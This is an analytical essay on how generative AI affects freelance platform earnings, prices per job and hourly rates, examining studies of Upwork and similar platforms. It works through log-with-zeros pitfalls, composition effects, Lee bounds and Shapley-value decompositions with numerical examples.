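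## Total earnings, and why they do not reveal prices

Total earnings equal accepted jobs times the average price per job, but readers cannot reliably calculate the change in price from a study's published estimates for earnings and job counts, because most freelancers earn nothing in most months.

Qiao and colleagues report that monthly earnings per worker from focal jobs fell 29.7 percent for translators and rose nearly 66.5 percent for web developers. The difference-in-differences coefficients, with the logarithm of those earnings as the outcome, are −0.353 and +0.510, respectively.

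Both results keep the same sign in the other checks. The coefficients are −0.277 and +0.382 when each field has its own time trend, and −0.168 and +0.208 with the synthetic control. Comparing only May to October of each year gives about −0.38 and +0.53, so the season does not explain the results. The journal version of the study, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, draws the same conclusions about earnings. But all these estimates use construction designers as the comparison group. Photographers' earnings coefficient is +1.018, so web developers would show a large loss if they were compared with photographers instead.

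### Subtracting the job count

When two quantities multiply, their logarithms add. It is therefore tempting to subtract the job-count coefficients (−0.094 and +0.062) from the earnings coefficients and treat the remainder as the change in price:

- Translators: −0.353 − (−0.094) = −0.259, or a 23 percent fall in price per job
- Web developers: 0.510 − 0.062 = 0.448, or a 57 percent rise

Qiao and colleagues do not read the 57 percent as a price increase, but a reader easily could. Such an increase would contradict the Cournot model, in which AI lowers the price. It would also be far larger than Upwork's own figure for coding freelancers, reported in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), which is only 11 percent more pay for the same jobs than in November 2022.

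The subtraction fails because the rule for logarithms applies only in months with at least one job. Like the job-count regressions, the earnings regressions include months without work (they have 2,276 × 16 and 3,139 × 16 observations), so the researchers must have added a constant to earnings too, presumably $1, before taking logarithms.

Suppose a translator goes from no jobs in a month to one job at $500. Log(jobs + 1) rises by 0.7, and log(earnings + 1) rises by 6.2. Subtracting the first change from the second leaves 5.5, which looks like an enormous price increase. For typical monthly earnings on the platform, starting or stopping work changes log(earnings + 1) by about six to eight.

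A larger example shows how this produces a false price change. Of 100 translators, 25 have one $500 job each in a typical month before ChatGPT, and 20 do afterward. The price never changes, and both jobs and earnings fall by exactly 20 percent. The regressions would give:

| Measure | Coefficient | Read as a percentage | "Price change" after subtracting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −0.035 | −3% | |
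| Earnings in thousands of dollars | −0.020 | −2% | +1% |
| Earnings in dollars | −0.311 | −27% | −24% |
| Earnings in cents | −0.541 | −42% | −40% |

The false 24 percent price drop is almost the same as the 23 percent calculated from the real translators' coefficients.

### How much of the effect could come from lost months

If AI changes only how often people have work, and not what they earn when they have it, the earnings coefficient should be roughly

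change in the chance of an active month × logarithm of earnings in an active month

Qiao and colleagues do not report the effect on active months, but the change in focal share can stand in for it because the share is usually 0 or 1. In the full sample, translators earned an average of $587 in an active month, and web developers earned $3,149. The natural logarithms of these amounts are about 6.4 and 8.1.

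| | Change in focal share | Log of earnings in an active month | Predicted coefficient | Published coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | −0.057 | 6.4 | −0.36 | −0.353 |
| Web developers | +0.064 | 8.1 | +0.52 | +0.510 |

The whole earnings effect could therefore arise with no change in price. This calculation is rough because it assumes that active months changed by as much as the focal share did, and that people earned as much in the months they gained or lost as in the others. It also uses averages for the full sample, which a few very large projects raise.

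That last assumption matters most for web developers, because the matched developers had smaller projects. At about $610 a job and two jobs per active month, the logarithm is 7.1 and the predicted coefficient is 0.45, which leaves 0.06 unexplained. The margin of error on the focal share alone is large enough to account for that difference. But developers had work in only about a fifth of months, so if the 0.06 is real, they earned roughly a third more in each active month. The calculation therefore cannot rule out a substantial rise in price.

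Other fields show a similar pattern. In 11 of the 13 fields, the earnings coefficient is 5.6 to 9.4 times the focal-share coefficient, roughly as expected if most of the effect came from whether freelancers had any work. Active months alone probably cannot explain the highest of these ratios. One exception is game design, where the ratio is 15.6, so game designers may also have earned more in the months they worked. The other is language tutoring and interpretation, where the focal share did not change and the fall in earnings (−0.159) is not statistically significant.

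The published percentages are unreliable even as measures of total earnings. The share of months in which translators were active fell by 5.7 points from an average of 16.9 percent. If nothing else changed, their average earnings would have fallen by about a third, which is close to the published 29.7 percent only by coincidence. The same calculation for web developers gives a rise of about 29 percent, less than half the published figure. For marketing, the coefficient of +1.251 would mean that earnings more than tripled, although the number of fulfilled marketing posts rose by only about 6 percent.

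### Why the unit of currency matters

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, prove that this problem affects every transformation that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is defined at zero. If a treatment changes how many people have a zero, researchers can get an estimate of any size by choosing the unit. Multiplying the outcome by a large number, a, changes the estimate by about

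log(a) × change in the chance of a non-zero outcome

The estimate depends on whether earnings are in dollars or cents because a rise from zero to $500 has no defined percentage change. Any formula that includes such a rise has to weight it against, say, a rise from $500 to $550, and with logarithms that weight depends on the unit. Changing the constant added before taking logarithms does not help, since adding one cent instead of one dollar has the same effect on the estimate as switching from dollars to cents.

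If Qiao and colleagues had measured earnings in cents, a would be 100 and its logarithm 4.6. If we again use the focal share for active months, the translators' coefficient would move from −0.353 to about −0.62, and their "29.7 percent" fall in earnings would become 46 percent. The developers' coefficient would move from 0.510 to about 0.80, and their rise would become 124 percent. Subtracting the job counts would then suggest that prices fell about 41 percent for translators and rose about 110 percent for developers, even though the payments were the same.

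Chen and Roth show that this happens in practice by repeating the analysis in ten papers from the *American Economic Review* with each outcome multiplied by 100. In five of them, the estimate changed by more than its original size. One of the ten was an experiment in South Africa that gave job seekers certified test results to show employers. The published effect on weekly hours was 0.201, which the paper interprets as 20 percent. With the same data, the estimate is 0.417 for yearly hours and 0.031 for full-time equivalents. Average hours were in fact 11 percent higher in the treated group.

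Even a highly significant coefficient may show only that people worked in fewer months. As earnings are measured in smaller units, the test for an effect on log earnings becomes a test for an effect on having any earnings at all.

### Measures that can handle zeros

A simple alternative is to average dollar earnings over all months, including those with no earnings, and report the percentage change. For the 100 translators above, the average falls from $125 to $100, a 20 percent drop in any currency. But a few high earners can dominate the average. The highest-earning web developer in Qiao and colleagues' data made $294,652 from jobs accepted in one month. That adds $27 to the month's average across all 10,778 developers, when a typical monthly average is about $650.

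Poisson regression estimates the same kind of percentage while also controlling for differences between workers and months. It was designed for counts but also works for amounts of money. In a difference-in-differences study, it assumes that without AI, average earnings in both groups would have changed by the same percentage. Chen and Roth illustrate this with bribes paid at the border between Mozambique and South Africa after a tariff cut:

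| | Average bribe before (meticais) | Average bribe after (meticais) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods with lower tariffs | 10,527 | 465 |
| Other goods | 4,742 | 1,172 |

Bribes on other goods fell by 75 percent. The same fall would have left the first group at 2,602 meticais, so the actual 465 is 82 percent lower. The original study's logarithmic coefficient was −3.7 with bribes measured in meticais, but would have been −0.11 with bribes measured in thousands of US dollars.

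Averages and Poisson regression make it possible to calculate the average price per job from earnings and job counts. Among the 100 translators, earnings and jobs both fall to 80 percent of their earlier level, so the average payment per job is unchanged (0.80 / 0.80 = 1). However, this average can change simply because the mix of jobs changes.

Researchers can also estimate separately how AI affects freelancers' chances of having any work in a month and how it affects their earnings in the months they work. But the second estimate can change even if nobody's pay does, because the people who work after ChatGPT's release may not be the same as those who worked before. Suppose three translators have one job each, at $200, $500 and $800, and AI replaces the translator with the $200 job. Average earnings among those with work rise from $500 to $650, although the other two are paid the same as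 before.

To deal with this, researchers can calculate a range for the effect on people who would have worked either way, by considering the most extreme possibilities for who dropped out. The range is often too wide to be useful. In the South African experiment, it runs from about 18 percent fewer hours to 33 percent more. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) applies this method to earnings in a US employment program from the 1970s and also gets ranges too wide to be informative without an extra assumption.

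Some researchers still use the logarithm but do not report effects as percentage changes. *Difference-in-differences with a mediator* (2026) uses the logarithm of earnings plus one and describes its results only as effects on "transformed earnings".

### Writers' earnings on Upwork

Hui and colleagues report the overall effects and each of the two parts separately. They count a job's pay in the month the job started and cap the highest 1 percent of monthly values. They then apply the inverse hyperbolic sine, one of the transformations that Chen and Roth's proof covers. The freelancers in their ChatGPT sample averaged $181 a month and had work in 18 percent of months, which works out to about $1,000 per active month.

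| Coefficient | Writers, after ChatGPT | Image freelancers, after image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, all months | −0.020 | −0.021 |
| Earnings, all months | −0.052 | −0.052 |
| Chance of any work | −0.012 | −0.014 |
| Jobs, months with work | −0.047 | −0.018 |
| Earnings, months with work | −0.051 | −0.028 |

Hui and colleagues describe the second row as a 5.2 percent fall in earnings, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* reports the same fall as 5 percent. It would be the same mistake as before to subtract the first row from the second and conclude that prices fell by about 3 percent in both groups.

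The choice of transformation changes the estimate. For large amounts, the inverse hyperbolic sine is close to the logarithm of twice the amount, so using it instead of log(1 + earnings) is like doubling every amount. By Chen and Roth's formula, switching to log(1 + earnings) should move the writers' coefficient by 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) × 0.012, from −0.052 to −0.044. Hui and colleagues report −0.043 in their robustness checks. If earnings were measured in cents, the published 5.2 percent decline would become about 10 percent.

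The overall earnings estimate gives no sign of lower prices. If each month that writers lost had been worth the average $1,000, the coefficient would have been about −0.09 even with no change in prices. The actual effect is smaller, so the lost months probably paid little.

Freelancers with higher past earnings lost a slightly larger share of their monthly income, but the difference has been overstated. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that each 1 percent increase in past earnings brings an additional 1.7 percent drop in monthly income. The same statement appears in the paper. At that rate, a writer with 50 percent higher past earnings than another would lose about half their income on top of the other's loss. But the paper transforms both past earnings and monthly income, so its coefficient of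 −0.017 means an extra drop of about 1.7 percent for a writer whose past earnings are about 2.7 times as high. For a 1 percent difference in past earnings, the extra drop is about 0.017 percent.

The months in which writers had work give better evidence about price. Jobs and earnings in those months fell by nearly the same amount (−0.047 and −0.051), which suggests that pay per job hardly changed. But the earnings estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.065, so prices could have risen or fallen by several percent. Writers who still had work may also have differed from those who lost it.

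Other versions of the analysis give different estimates. When Hui and colleagues match writers to similar freelancers, the earnings coefficient for months with work is −0.083. When they compare writers with themselves a year earlier, it is −0.317, while the coefficient for jobs is only −0.022. Together, these last two figures would imply a price drop of about a quarter. But this comparison includes no other occupation, so any general fall in pay on Upwork would look like an effect of AI. Some recent contracts may also have been unfinished and not yet paid in full when the researchers collected the data in April 2023, whereas most contracts from a year earlier would have been complete.

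Hui and colleagues ran a Poisson regression on job counts and found a coefficient of −0.154, or a 14 percent fall in writers' jobs. This agrees with the rough figure calculated from their separate estimates. They do not report the same regression for earnings, which readers would need to calculate the change in average payment per job.

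## Price per job

Freelance platforms have prices only for jobs that a client awards and a freelancer accepts. The average price can therefore change because the same work pays more or less, or because the mix of jobs changes, which is called a composition effect. If AI mostly replaces freelancers on small, simple jobs, the composition effect raises the average price in the fields that are losing work.

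### How the average can rise while every price falls

Suppose the translators on a platform accept 60 simple jobs a month at $50 each and 40 complex jobs at $300. Clients then start translating half of the simple texts with ChatGPT, and competition for the remaining work lowers every price by 10 percent.

| | Simple jobs | Complex jobs | Average price | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 at $50 | 40 at $300 | $150 | $15,000 |
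| Half the simple jobs disappear | 30 at $50 | 40 at $300 | $193 | $13,500 |
| Every price also falls 10 percent | 30 at $45 | 40 at $270 | $174 | $12,150 |

In the last row, translators have fewer jobs, get less for each kind of job and earn 19 percent less in total, yet the average price per job is up 16 percent. The price of each kind of job would have to fall by more than 22 percent before the average dropped below $150.

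Using the median doesn't help. It jumps from $50 to $270, because simple jobs are no longer the majority. Averaging the logarithms of prices, as economists often do, gives a rise of 22 percent.

The average price can also fall in a field that is gaining work, even when individual prices stay the same. If new clients add 60 simple jobs to the first row, the average falls from $150 to $112.50.

### The missing estimate for translators and developers

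Qiao and colleagues define price per job and use it to match workers, but they report no estimate of AI's effect on it in their main text. The abstracts of the conference version, *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2024), and the 2026 journal version mention only work volume and earnings.

The effect would be hard to estimate from these data, which have no price for most months. Comparing each translator with their own earlier record would account for changes in who is working, but not for changes in what they work on. If someone who used to translate both menus and higher-priced contracts now translates only contracts, their average price rises even if contracts pay the same as before.

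The measure also gives every active month the same weight, however many jobs it contains. Dividing total earnings by the number of jobs gives noticeably lower prices:

| | Average of monthly prices | Total earnings divided by jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | $320 | $258 |
| Web developers | $2,226 | about $1,620 |
| Construction designers | $705 | $589 |

The gap arises mainly because months with many jobs tend to have cheaper ones, so AI can affect the two averages differently. Suppose a translator has nine $50 jobs in one month and a single $500 job in the next. The average of the two monthly prices is $275, and the average per job is $95. If AI replaces eight of the nine small jobs, the average of the monthly prices stays at $275, while the average per job rises from $95 to $275.

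### Higher budgets for the posts that remain

Demirci and colleagues find that the writing and coding jobs clients still post are more complex and offer higher pay. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* reports figures from 1.4 million posts between July 2021 and July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, client budgets for these jobs rose by 5.71 percent, the number of required skills by 2.18 percent and applications per post by 8.57 percent.

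The loss of cheaper posts could explain the whole 5.7 percent increase in the average budget. If the 21 percent of posts that disappeared had budgets about 21 percent below the overall average, the average for the remaining posts would rise by that much even if clients offered the same amount as before for a given job. If the lost posts had budgets of half the average, their disappearance alone would have raised the average by 13 percent, and budgets for similar jobs would have to have fallen by about 7 percent to bring the increase down to 5.7 percent.

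Distinguishing between these cases would require knowing how budgets changed for jobs of equal complexity. Neither the paper's abstract nor The Decoder's summary includes such an estimate. The number of required skills would be only a rough control for complexity, because a job translating a restaurant menu and one translating a patent might both list "translation" as the only skill needed. If budgets still rose after controlling for the number of skills, the increase could come from longer or harder jobs.

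The increase in applications suggests that freelancers' bargaining position weakened. Clients set budgets before seeing any applications, so budgets can rise while the prices freelancers accept fall.

### Why AI-related posts have bigger budgets

Chin and colleagues also study posted budgets, but they compare two kinds of post instead of two periods. A language model reads each Upwork post's title, description, skills and category. It labels the post AI-related if the client wants AI skills, requires AI tools or needs someone to improve AI output. The researchers then fit a regression to the fixed-price posts:

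log(budget) = subcategory + month + β × AI-related + remainder

The first two terms account for differences in budget between kinds of work and between months. The published gap of 52 percent corresponds to a β of about 0.42.

Without these adjustments, the gap is about 70 percent. Comparing similar work may explain only part of the difference between 70 and 52 percent, because the 70 percent figure uses ordinary averages and the 52 percent figure uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of very large budgets.

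AI-related posts and other posts are for different projects, so the 52 percent difference in their budgets doesn't measure AI's effect on price. Within web development, one client may want a chatbot connected to a customer database, and another may want new opening hours on a café's website. Only the first post is AI-related, and the chatbot would have been more expensive before ChatGPT too. The comparison also doesn't show changes that affect both groups equally. If AI had cut every budget on Upwork by 20 percent, AI-related posts would still have budgets 52 percent higher than the rest. Chin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive.

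Project size probably accounts for most of the price gap between AI-related and other fixed-price projects. AI-related hourly contracts take more hours at slightly higher posted rates, which together make them about 43 percent more expensive. If fixed-price projects differ in size by the same amount, a gap of about 6 percent remains. The comparison is rough because the hours cover only the first 90 days after a hire.

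In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) find a similar gap on Freelancer.com. Posts that involve generative AI have a median minimum budget 1.42 times that of other posts, and they attract 1.88 times as many bids. This comparison does not adjust for the kind of work, and 69 percent of the AI posts are in IT and software. As on Upwork, clients who post AI jobs are asking for different projects from other clients.

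### Budgets are not payments

A freelancer may bid below the posted budget or persuade the client to pay more, and they may agree to change the project's size once work begins. Most job posts on the platform that Liu and colleagues studied never led to a completed job.

Unfilled posts matter most when their budgets differ from those of filled posts. Suppose clients post ten jobs at $100 and ten at $300, and hire for all of the $100 jobs but only two of the $300 jobs. The average budget is $200, but the average payment is $133, even though every client who hires pays the full budget. If AI makes clients more likely to post ambitious projects that they later abandon, the average budget will rise without any freelancer earning more.

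Payment data also leave out low offers that freelancers refuse. A client who once paid $50 for a translation may now offer $30. If the translator declines and the client uses ChatGPT instead, the average price doesn't include the $30 offer.

### More contracts at a lower average

In a July press release, Upwork (2026) gave figures for contracts instead of posts. It reported that the number of contracts started in "generative AI and creative production" had grown by 90 percent in a year, while earnings per contract had fallen by 13 percent. The figures are for the first quarter of 2026, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

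If both figures cover the same contracts, total earnings in the category grew by about 65 percent:

1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65

The average could have fallen without any particular job paying less. Suppose the category had 100 contracts at $100 each a year earlier, and now has 100 just like them plus 90 new ones at about $73 each. The average falls to $87, although the original kind of work pays as much as before. Upwork suggests that simpler AI work may become less lucrative as it spreads. That could mean lower prices for the same work, but the average would also fall if clients had only added smaller jobs.

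Upwork reports that in another category, "AI-augmented professional services", where specialists use AI in an established field, volume grew by 72 percent and earnings rose by 22 percent. It is unclear from the press release whether the earnings figure is per contract or in total. If it is per contract, total earnings more than doubled, and if it is in total, the average contract paid 29 percent less.

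### The loss of small contracts

Some evidence suggests that small jobs are disappearing faster than large ones. Huxiu reports that Upwork's management said on its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI adoption had clearly hurt client activity on contracts of $500 or less. Barchart, a financial news site, refers to "lower-value work" in its account of the call and adds that worries about war had slowed higher-value contracts. Losing small contracts raises the average price per job, while a slowdown in large ones lowers it.

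Huxiu also cites the data firm Vollna's counts of Upwork job posts. Posts marked entry-level fell from nearly 15 percent of the total in 2024 to under 9 percent in 2025. If entry-level jobs pay half as much as others, that change alone would raise the average price by about 3 percent. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell another 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for all posts. On Fiverr, active buyers fell 21.9 percent in a year, while the number of clients with projects worth over $1,000 rose 13 percent.

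A similar composition effect can appear in spending per client, which Upwork presents to investors as a sign of growth. According to a transcript from Intrinsic Alpha, chief executive Hayden Brown said on the same call that the company's recent successes would "continue to drive spend per client up". In its first-quarter results, Upwork (2026) reported that clients had spent $987 million, almost exactly the same as a year earlier, while the number of active clients had fallen from 812,000 to 784,000. That works out to a 3.5 percent rise in spending per client for the quarter. (Upwork's own figure, which appears to cover a full year of spending, is 5 percent.) If the departed clients had spent very little, the average could have risen this much even if the remaining clients spent hardly any more than before.

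### Bargaining with AI as the alternative

In Hasan's interviews with Bangladeshi freelancers, one participant recalled an unwritten rule among the freelancers he knew that nobody would design a logo for less than $5. Now, he said, people design them for $1 to $3. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and then AI and template sites such as Canva. In his words, "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down". Another participant said clients can now normally get small items, such as images and content ideas, for free.

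One of Hasan's participants found that a client can demand a lower price just by saying that AI could do the work. A bargaining example shows why this can succeed. Suppose a translation is worth $100 to a client and the translator won't work for less than $40. If they split the difference, the price is $70. If the client believes ChatGPT would give them a translation worth $30, after allowing for the time it takes to fix, they will pay a translator at most $70, and splitting the difference gives $55. The client can be wrong about ChatGPT and still get the lower price, as long as they are willing to walk away.

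If the client instead believes that the ChatGPT version is worth $70, the most they will pay is $30, which is below the translator's minimum, so there is no deal. The same belief about AI can therefore lower the price of some jobs and eliminate others, and the average price includes only the jobs that still take place.

The interviews are weak evidence of how common this is. None of the three participants who described price pressure directly was a software developer. Hasan recruited participants through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and most were students. They described prices from memory and could only guess at clients' reasons. No participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan presents the link between widespread AI use and falling prices as a proposition to test, and suggests tracking what clients offer for the same category of task over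 time.

### Tracking the same types of job

The simplest way to follow Hasan's suggestion is to compare prices within narrow types of job, such as translating 1,000 words of general German text into English. Researchers can then combine the types into one figure by keeping the original mix of jobs, much as a consumer price index uses a fixed basket of goods. In the first example, the basket is 60 simple jobs and 40 complex ones. At the new prices of $45 and $270, the average is $135, 10 percent below the original $150. This is the correct change in price, however many simple jobs disappeared.

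Prices can't be compared over time for types of jobs that have disappeared, which have no current price, or for new types, which have no earlier one. Huxiu cites Upwork research that found projects hiring people to repair or finish AI output increased 70 percent in a year. Many of these jobs have no close equivalent from before ChatGPT.

The work within a job type can also change. A client who used to order a translation from scratch may now send a ChatGPT draft for correction under the same heading. If the price falls from $50 to $30 and the time from three hours to one, the translator earns less per job but more per hour. A fixed basket would show this as a 40 percent price cut.

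### Splitting the change in the average

Researchers can also measure how much of a change in the average comes from the mix of jobs and how much from prices. With *s* for each type's share of jobs and *p* for its price, the change in the average is

Σ (change in *s*) × (old *p*) + Σ (old *s*) × (change in *p*) + Σ (change in *s*) × (change in *p*)

where Σ means adding up over all types. In the example, the share of simple jobs falls from 60 to about 43 percent, and the share of complex jobs rises from 40 to about 57 percent.

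| Part | Calculation | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix at old prices | 0.171 × ($300 − $50) | +$42.86 |
| Different prices for the old mix | 0.6 × (−$5) + 0.4 × (−$30) | −$15.00 |
| Both together | −0.171 × (−$5) + 0.171 × (−$30) | −$4.29 |
| Total | | +$23.57 |

The second row shows the same 10 percent fall as the fixed basket. The last part results from both causes together, because the complex jobs, whose price fell by more dollars, now make up a larger share.

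Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, apply this method to AI exposure instead of price, using 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They group the advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs account for 52 percent of the fall in average exposure, changes within the groups for about 39 percent, and their combined effect for the rest.

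They found that employers were changing the tasks in their advertisements even when the occupation, industry and seniority stayed the same. If clients on freelance platforms do this too, a price change within a category like "translation" partly reflects different work. Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer jobs in each one from which to calculate a price. A researcher who put all the jobs in the example into a single category would count the whole $23.57 as a price increase.

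### Bounds when the missing jobs are unknown

When researchers have prices but no reliable information about the type of job, they can still calculate a range for the effect, as with earnings, using a method that the economist David Lee published in 2009. They calculate the comparison group's average price twice, once without its cheapest jobs and once without its most expensive, each time leaving out the same proportion of jobs as the group exposed to AI lost.

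Suppose one market has no access to AI and still has the original 100 jobs, while an otherwise identical market has AI and is left with 70 jobs at an average of $174. AI has removed 30 percent of the jobs, so the researcher removes 30 from the market without AI:

| Jobs removed from the market without AI | Average of the other 70 | Implied effect of AI on price |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 cheapest | $193 | −10% |
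| The 30 most expensive | $86 | +103% |

The effect on the price of jobs that would have existed with or without AI is between these two figures. The true effect, −10 percent, is at one end of this range because AI replaced only the lowest-priced jobs. Simply comparing $174 with $150 would give +16 percent, which is within the range but has the wrong sign.

The range is narrower when fewer jobs are missing. If AI had removed only five of the simple jobs and lowered every price by 10 percent, the range would be −10 to −2 percent. Even without knowing which jobs had disappeared, the researcher could then conclude that prices had fallen.

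The method assumes that AI only removes jobs or only adds them. If it eliminates simple translations but also creates work correcting ChatGPT's mistakes, the net loss understates how many of the original jobs disappeared, and the true effect can be outside the range. The method also works best when exposure to AI is random. In freelance studies it isn't, so researchers need further assumptions about what would have happened without AI.

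For Qiao and colleagues' translators, the range of possible price changes would be too wide to be useful. Their active months may have fallen by about a third, and their prices average $320 with a standard deviation of $1,086. If prices follow a lognormal curve (many small values and a few very large ones), removing the most expensive third would leave an average of about $60, while removing the cheapest third would leave about $470. If the average stayed at $320, prices for the remaining jobs could therefore have done anything from falling by about a third to rising more than fivefold. Liu and colleagues' finding that posts fell most in low-budget submarkets suggests that AI mostly takes cheap jobs, which would make the lower end of the range more plausible.

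## Hourly rates and hours worked

A freelancer can earn less per job but more per hour if AI saves enough time. Theories of AI's effect on freelancers differ most on the effective hourly rate, which is payment divided by the hours actually worked. Platforms record this rate less often than the posted rate on a freelancer's profile or the contracted rate in an hourly contract, neither of which necessarily changes when the work gets faster.

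### One faster job under two contracts

Ana, the hypothetical translator, posts a rate of $40 an hour. A manual used to take her ten hours, and she charged $400 for it. With AI she needs five hours, and competition lowers the price to $300. The last column shows what happens if she works on an hourly contract instead.

| | Before AI | With AI, fixed price | With AI, hourly contract |
|---|---|---|---|
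| Posted rate | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Contracted rate | $40 if hourly | None | $40 |
| Hours worked | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Client pays | $400 | $300 | $200 |
| Effective rate | $40 | $60 | $40 |

With a fixed price, the client pays 25 percent less and Ana's effective rate rises by 50 percent. A study would find a loss if it measured prices and no change if it measured posted rates. The effective rate rises whenever hours fall by a larger percentage than the price. Hasan cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40 percent. A freelancer with the same saving would earn more per hour as long as the price fell by less than 40 percent.

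On the hourly contract, the client gets the whole benefit of Ana's speed. To earn $300 for the manual, she would have to charge $60 an hour, and to earn the original $400, she would have to charge $80. At $80, she would be listed next to translators who charge $40, and new clients could not easily tell that she is twice as fast. Freelancers who save a lot of time therefore have a reason to prefer fixed prices. If many of them switch, the remaining hourly contracts will be held mostly by freelancers whose work AI has not made much faster.

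Ana's hourly income can also recover if clients spend their savings on more work. Chin and colleagues suggest that lower costs may encourage clients to try more versions of a project and refine it for longer. They compare this to the rebound effect in energy use, where people with more efficient machines use more energy than expected. But their evidence, like their budget figures, compares different projects rather than the same projects before and after AI.

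The effective hourly rate also depends on whether unpaid time counts. One of Hasan's participants said the price of logos had fallen from at least $5 to between $1 and $3. Suppose a designer once spent two hours on a $5 logo and now spends 15 minutes on a $2 one. Pay for the design time rises from $2.50 to $8 an hour. But if each job also takes an hour of writing proposals and messaging the client, pay falls slightly, from $1.67 to $1.60 an hour. Hasan adds that freelancers have to learn the new tools in their own time, and counting that time lowers the rate further.

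### How few rates the data contain

On a fixed-price job, the client pays for a finished manual, so the platform doesn't need to track how long it took. Ana also has little reason to tell a client that she spent only five hours on a $300 job. Researchers therefore usually leave fixed-price jobs out of studies of hourly pay.

Qiao and colleagues' data show how much this removes.

| | Worker-months with a price | Worker-months with an hourly rate | Share | Average hourly rate |
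|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 17,449 | 4,793 | 27% | $21.61 |
| Web developers | 35,398 | 20,019 | 57% | $29.06 |
| Construction designers | 14,312 | 5,442 | 38% | $26.10 |

Qiao and colleagues use the hourly rate to match workers but do not report AI's effect on it in their main text. A reliable estimate for translators would be hard to get. If the 2,276 matched translators and designers had hourly work as often as the full sample, they would have about 2,100 monthly observations of an hourly rate over the 16 months, or less than one each. The matched workers were probably more active than the full sample, but a before-and-after comparison needs at least one observation from each period for the same worker.

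Translators with hourly contracts may also differ from other translators. Written translation is easy to price by the word or document, so hourly contracts may be more common for open-ended work, such as helping a company with its correspondence. AI could affect pay for the two kinds of work differently.

### What clients look at when they hire

Siddiq and Zhang approach rates from the client's side. They ask whether AI has changed how far a freelancer's qualifications and posted rate predict who gets hired. They use the same 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts as for their estimate of job counts. They sort the information on each profile into four groups:

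- **Self-presentation:** title, description, skill tags and country
- **Credentials:** education, past employment and portfolio
- **Reputation:** earlier contracts, clients' comments, ratings and badges
- **Price:** posted hourly rate

They call the first three "human capital signals". Most of this information is text, which a regression cannot use directly, so they have a language model convert the text in each group into 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When they paired each worker with the one whose self-presentation was most similar, the two worked in the same broad field 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for random pairs.

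For each quarter, a linear regression predicts a freelancer's contracts from all four groups. The regression is fitted to other freelancers, so the freelancer's own contracts don't affect the prediction. In a typical quarter, the predictions explain about a third of the variation in contracts between freelancers.

The next step is to divide each prediction among the four groups, which is difficult because the groups overlap. For example, if experienced freelancers tend to charge more, the posted rate will seem to add less once the model includes experience. Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by adding the groups in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes.

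Suppose there are only two groups of variables, human capital and price. Ana's predicted demand exceeds the average freelancer's by 0.20 if the model uses only her human capital, by 0.10 if it uses only her price, and by 0.24 if it uses both.

| | Human capital | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution when added first | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Contribution when added second | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.17 | 0.07 |

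The two averages add up to 0.24, so they account for the whole prediction. Four groups have 16 possible combinations, and Siddiq and Zhang fit a model for each.

Finally, they use difference-in-differences to compare how the Shapley values changed after ChatGPT's release in fields with more and less AI exposure. They report that human capital signals became 7.8 percent less important and price 1.1 percent more important in the most exposed fields, relative to a field with no exposure. From April 2025 to March 2026, the changes were larger, at −10.1 and +1.8 percent. Two other prediction methods and another embedding model gave similar results. They conclude that hiring in exposed fields now depends less on human capital and more on price.

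### Why a Shapley value is not a weight

The 7.8 percent is the share of the fall in predicted demand that the model assigns to human capital signals, not a loss in their influence. The study's Shapley values, which can be positive or negative, measure how far a group of signals raises or lowers a freelancer's predicted demand. The coefficients for the four groups add up to −0.071, close to the estimated fall in contracts of −0.073. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the total has to match, and say the important result is how it divides among the groups.

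But that division could appear even if clients chose among freelancers in each occupation exactly as before. Descriptions, employment histories and past contract titles indicate a freelancer's occupation as well as their ability, while a posted rate gives little information about occupation. If clients hire fewer translators, the regression will link text about translation to fewer contracts, and the human capital values will fall for every translator. The fall would therefore tend to appear across the three human capital groups and largely not in price, which is what Siddiq and Zhang find.

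The rise in price's Shapley value is also ambiguous, because the value can rise even if price becomes a weaker predictor of demand. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates tended to get more contracts. Suppose each extra $10 an hour went with 0.02 more predicted demand. Price would then contribute −0.04 for a translator charging $20 less than average. If the link weakened to 0.015 per $10, the contribution would rise by 0.01 to −0.03, about as large a rise as in the study. This could explain the result if freelancers in exposed fields charge less than average, as translators do in Qiao and colleagues' data.

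### Did work move to cheaper freelancers?

In a second, more direct test from the same study, Siddiq and Zhang split the freelancers into top and bottom halves by the strength of their human capital signals before ChatGPT, and separately by posted rate. Under both splits, the top half started with more contracts. The table shows how much more this gap narrowed in the most exposed fields than in an unexposed one, on the logarithmic scale.

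| | Whole period after ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak human capital | −0.064 | −0.109 |
| High and low posted rates | −0.033 (not significant) | −0.082 |

Work seems to have moved toward cheaper freelancers, though the evidence is clear only in the last year. This shift fits the theory of commoditization, since clients who expect similar work from everyone have less reason to pay more. It also helps rule out the possibility that clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, which would have moved work toward more expensive freelancers.

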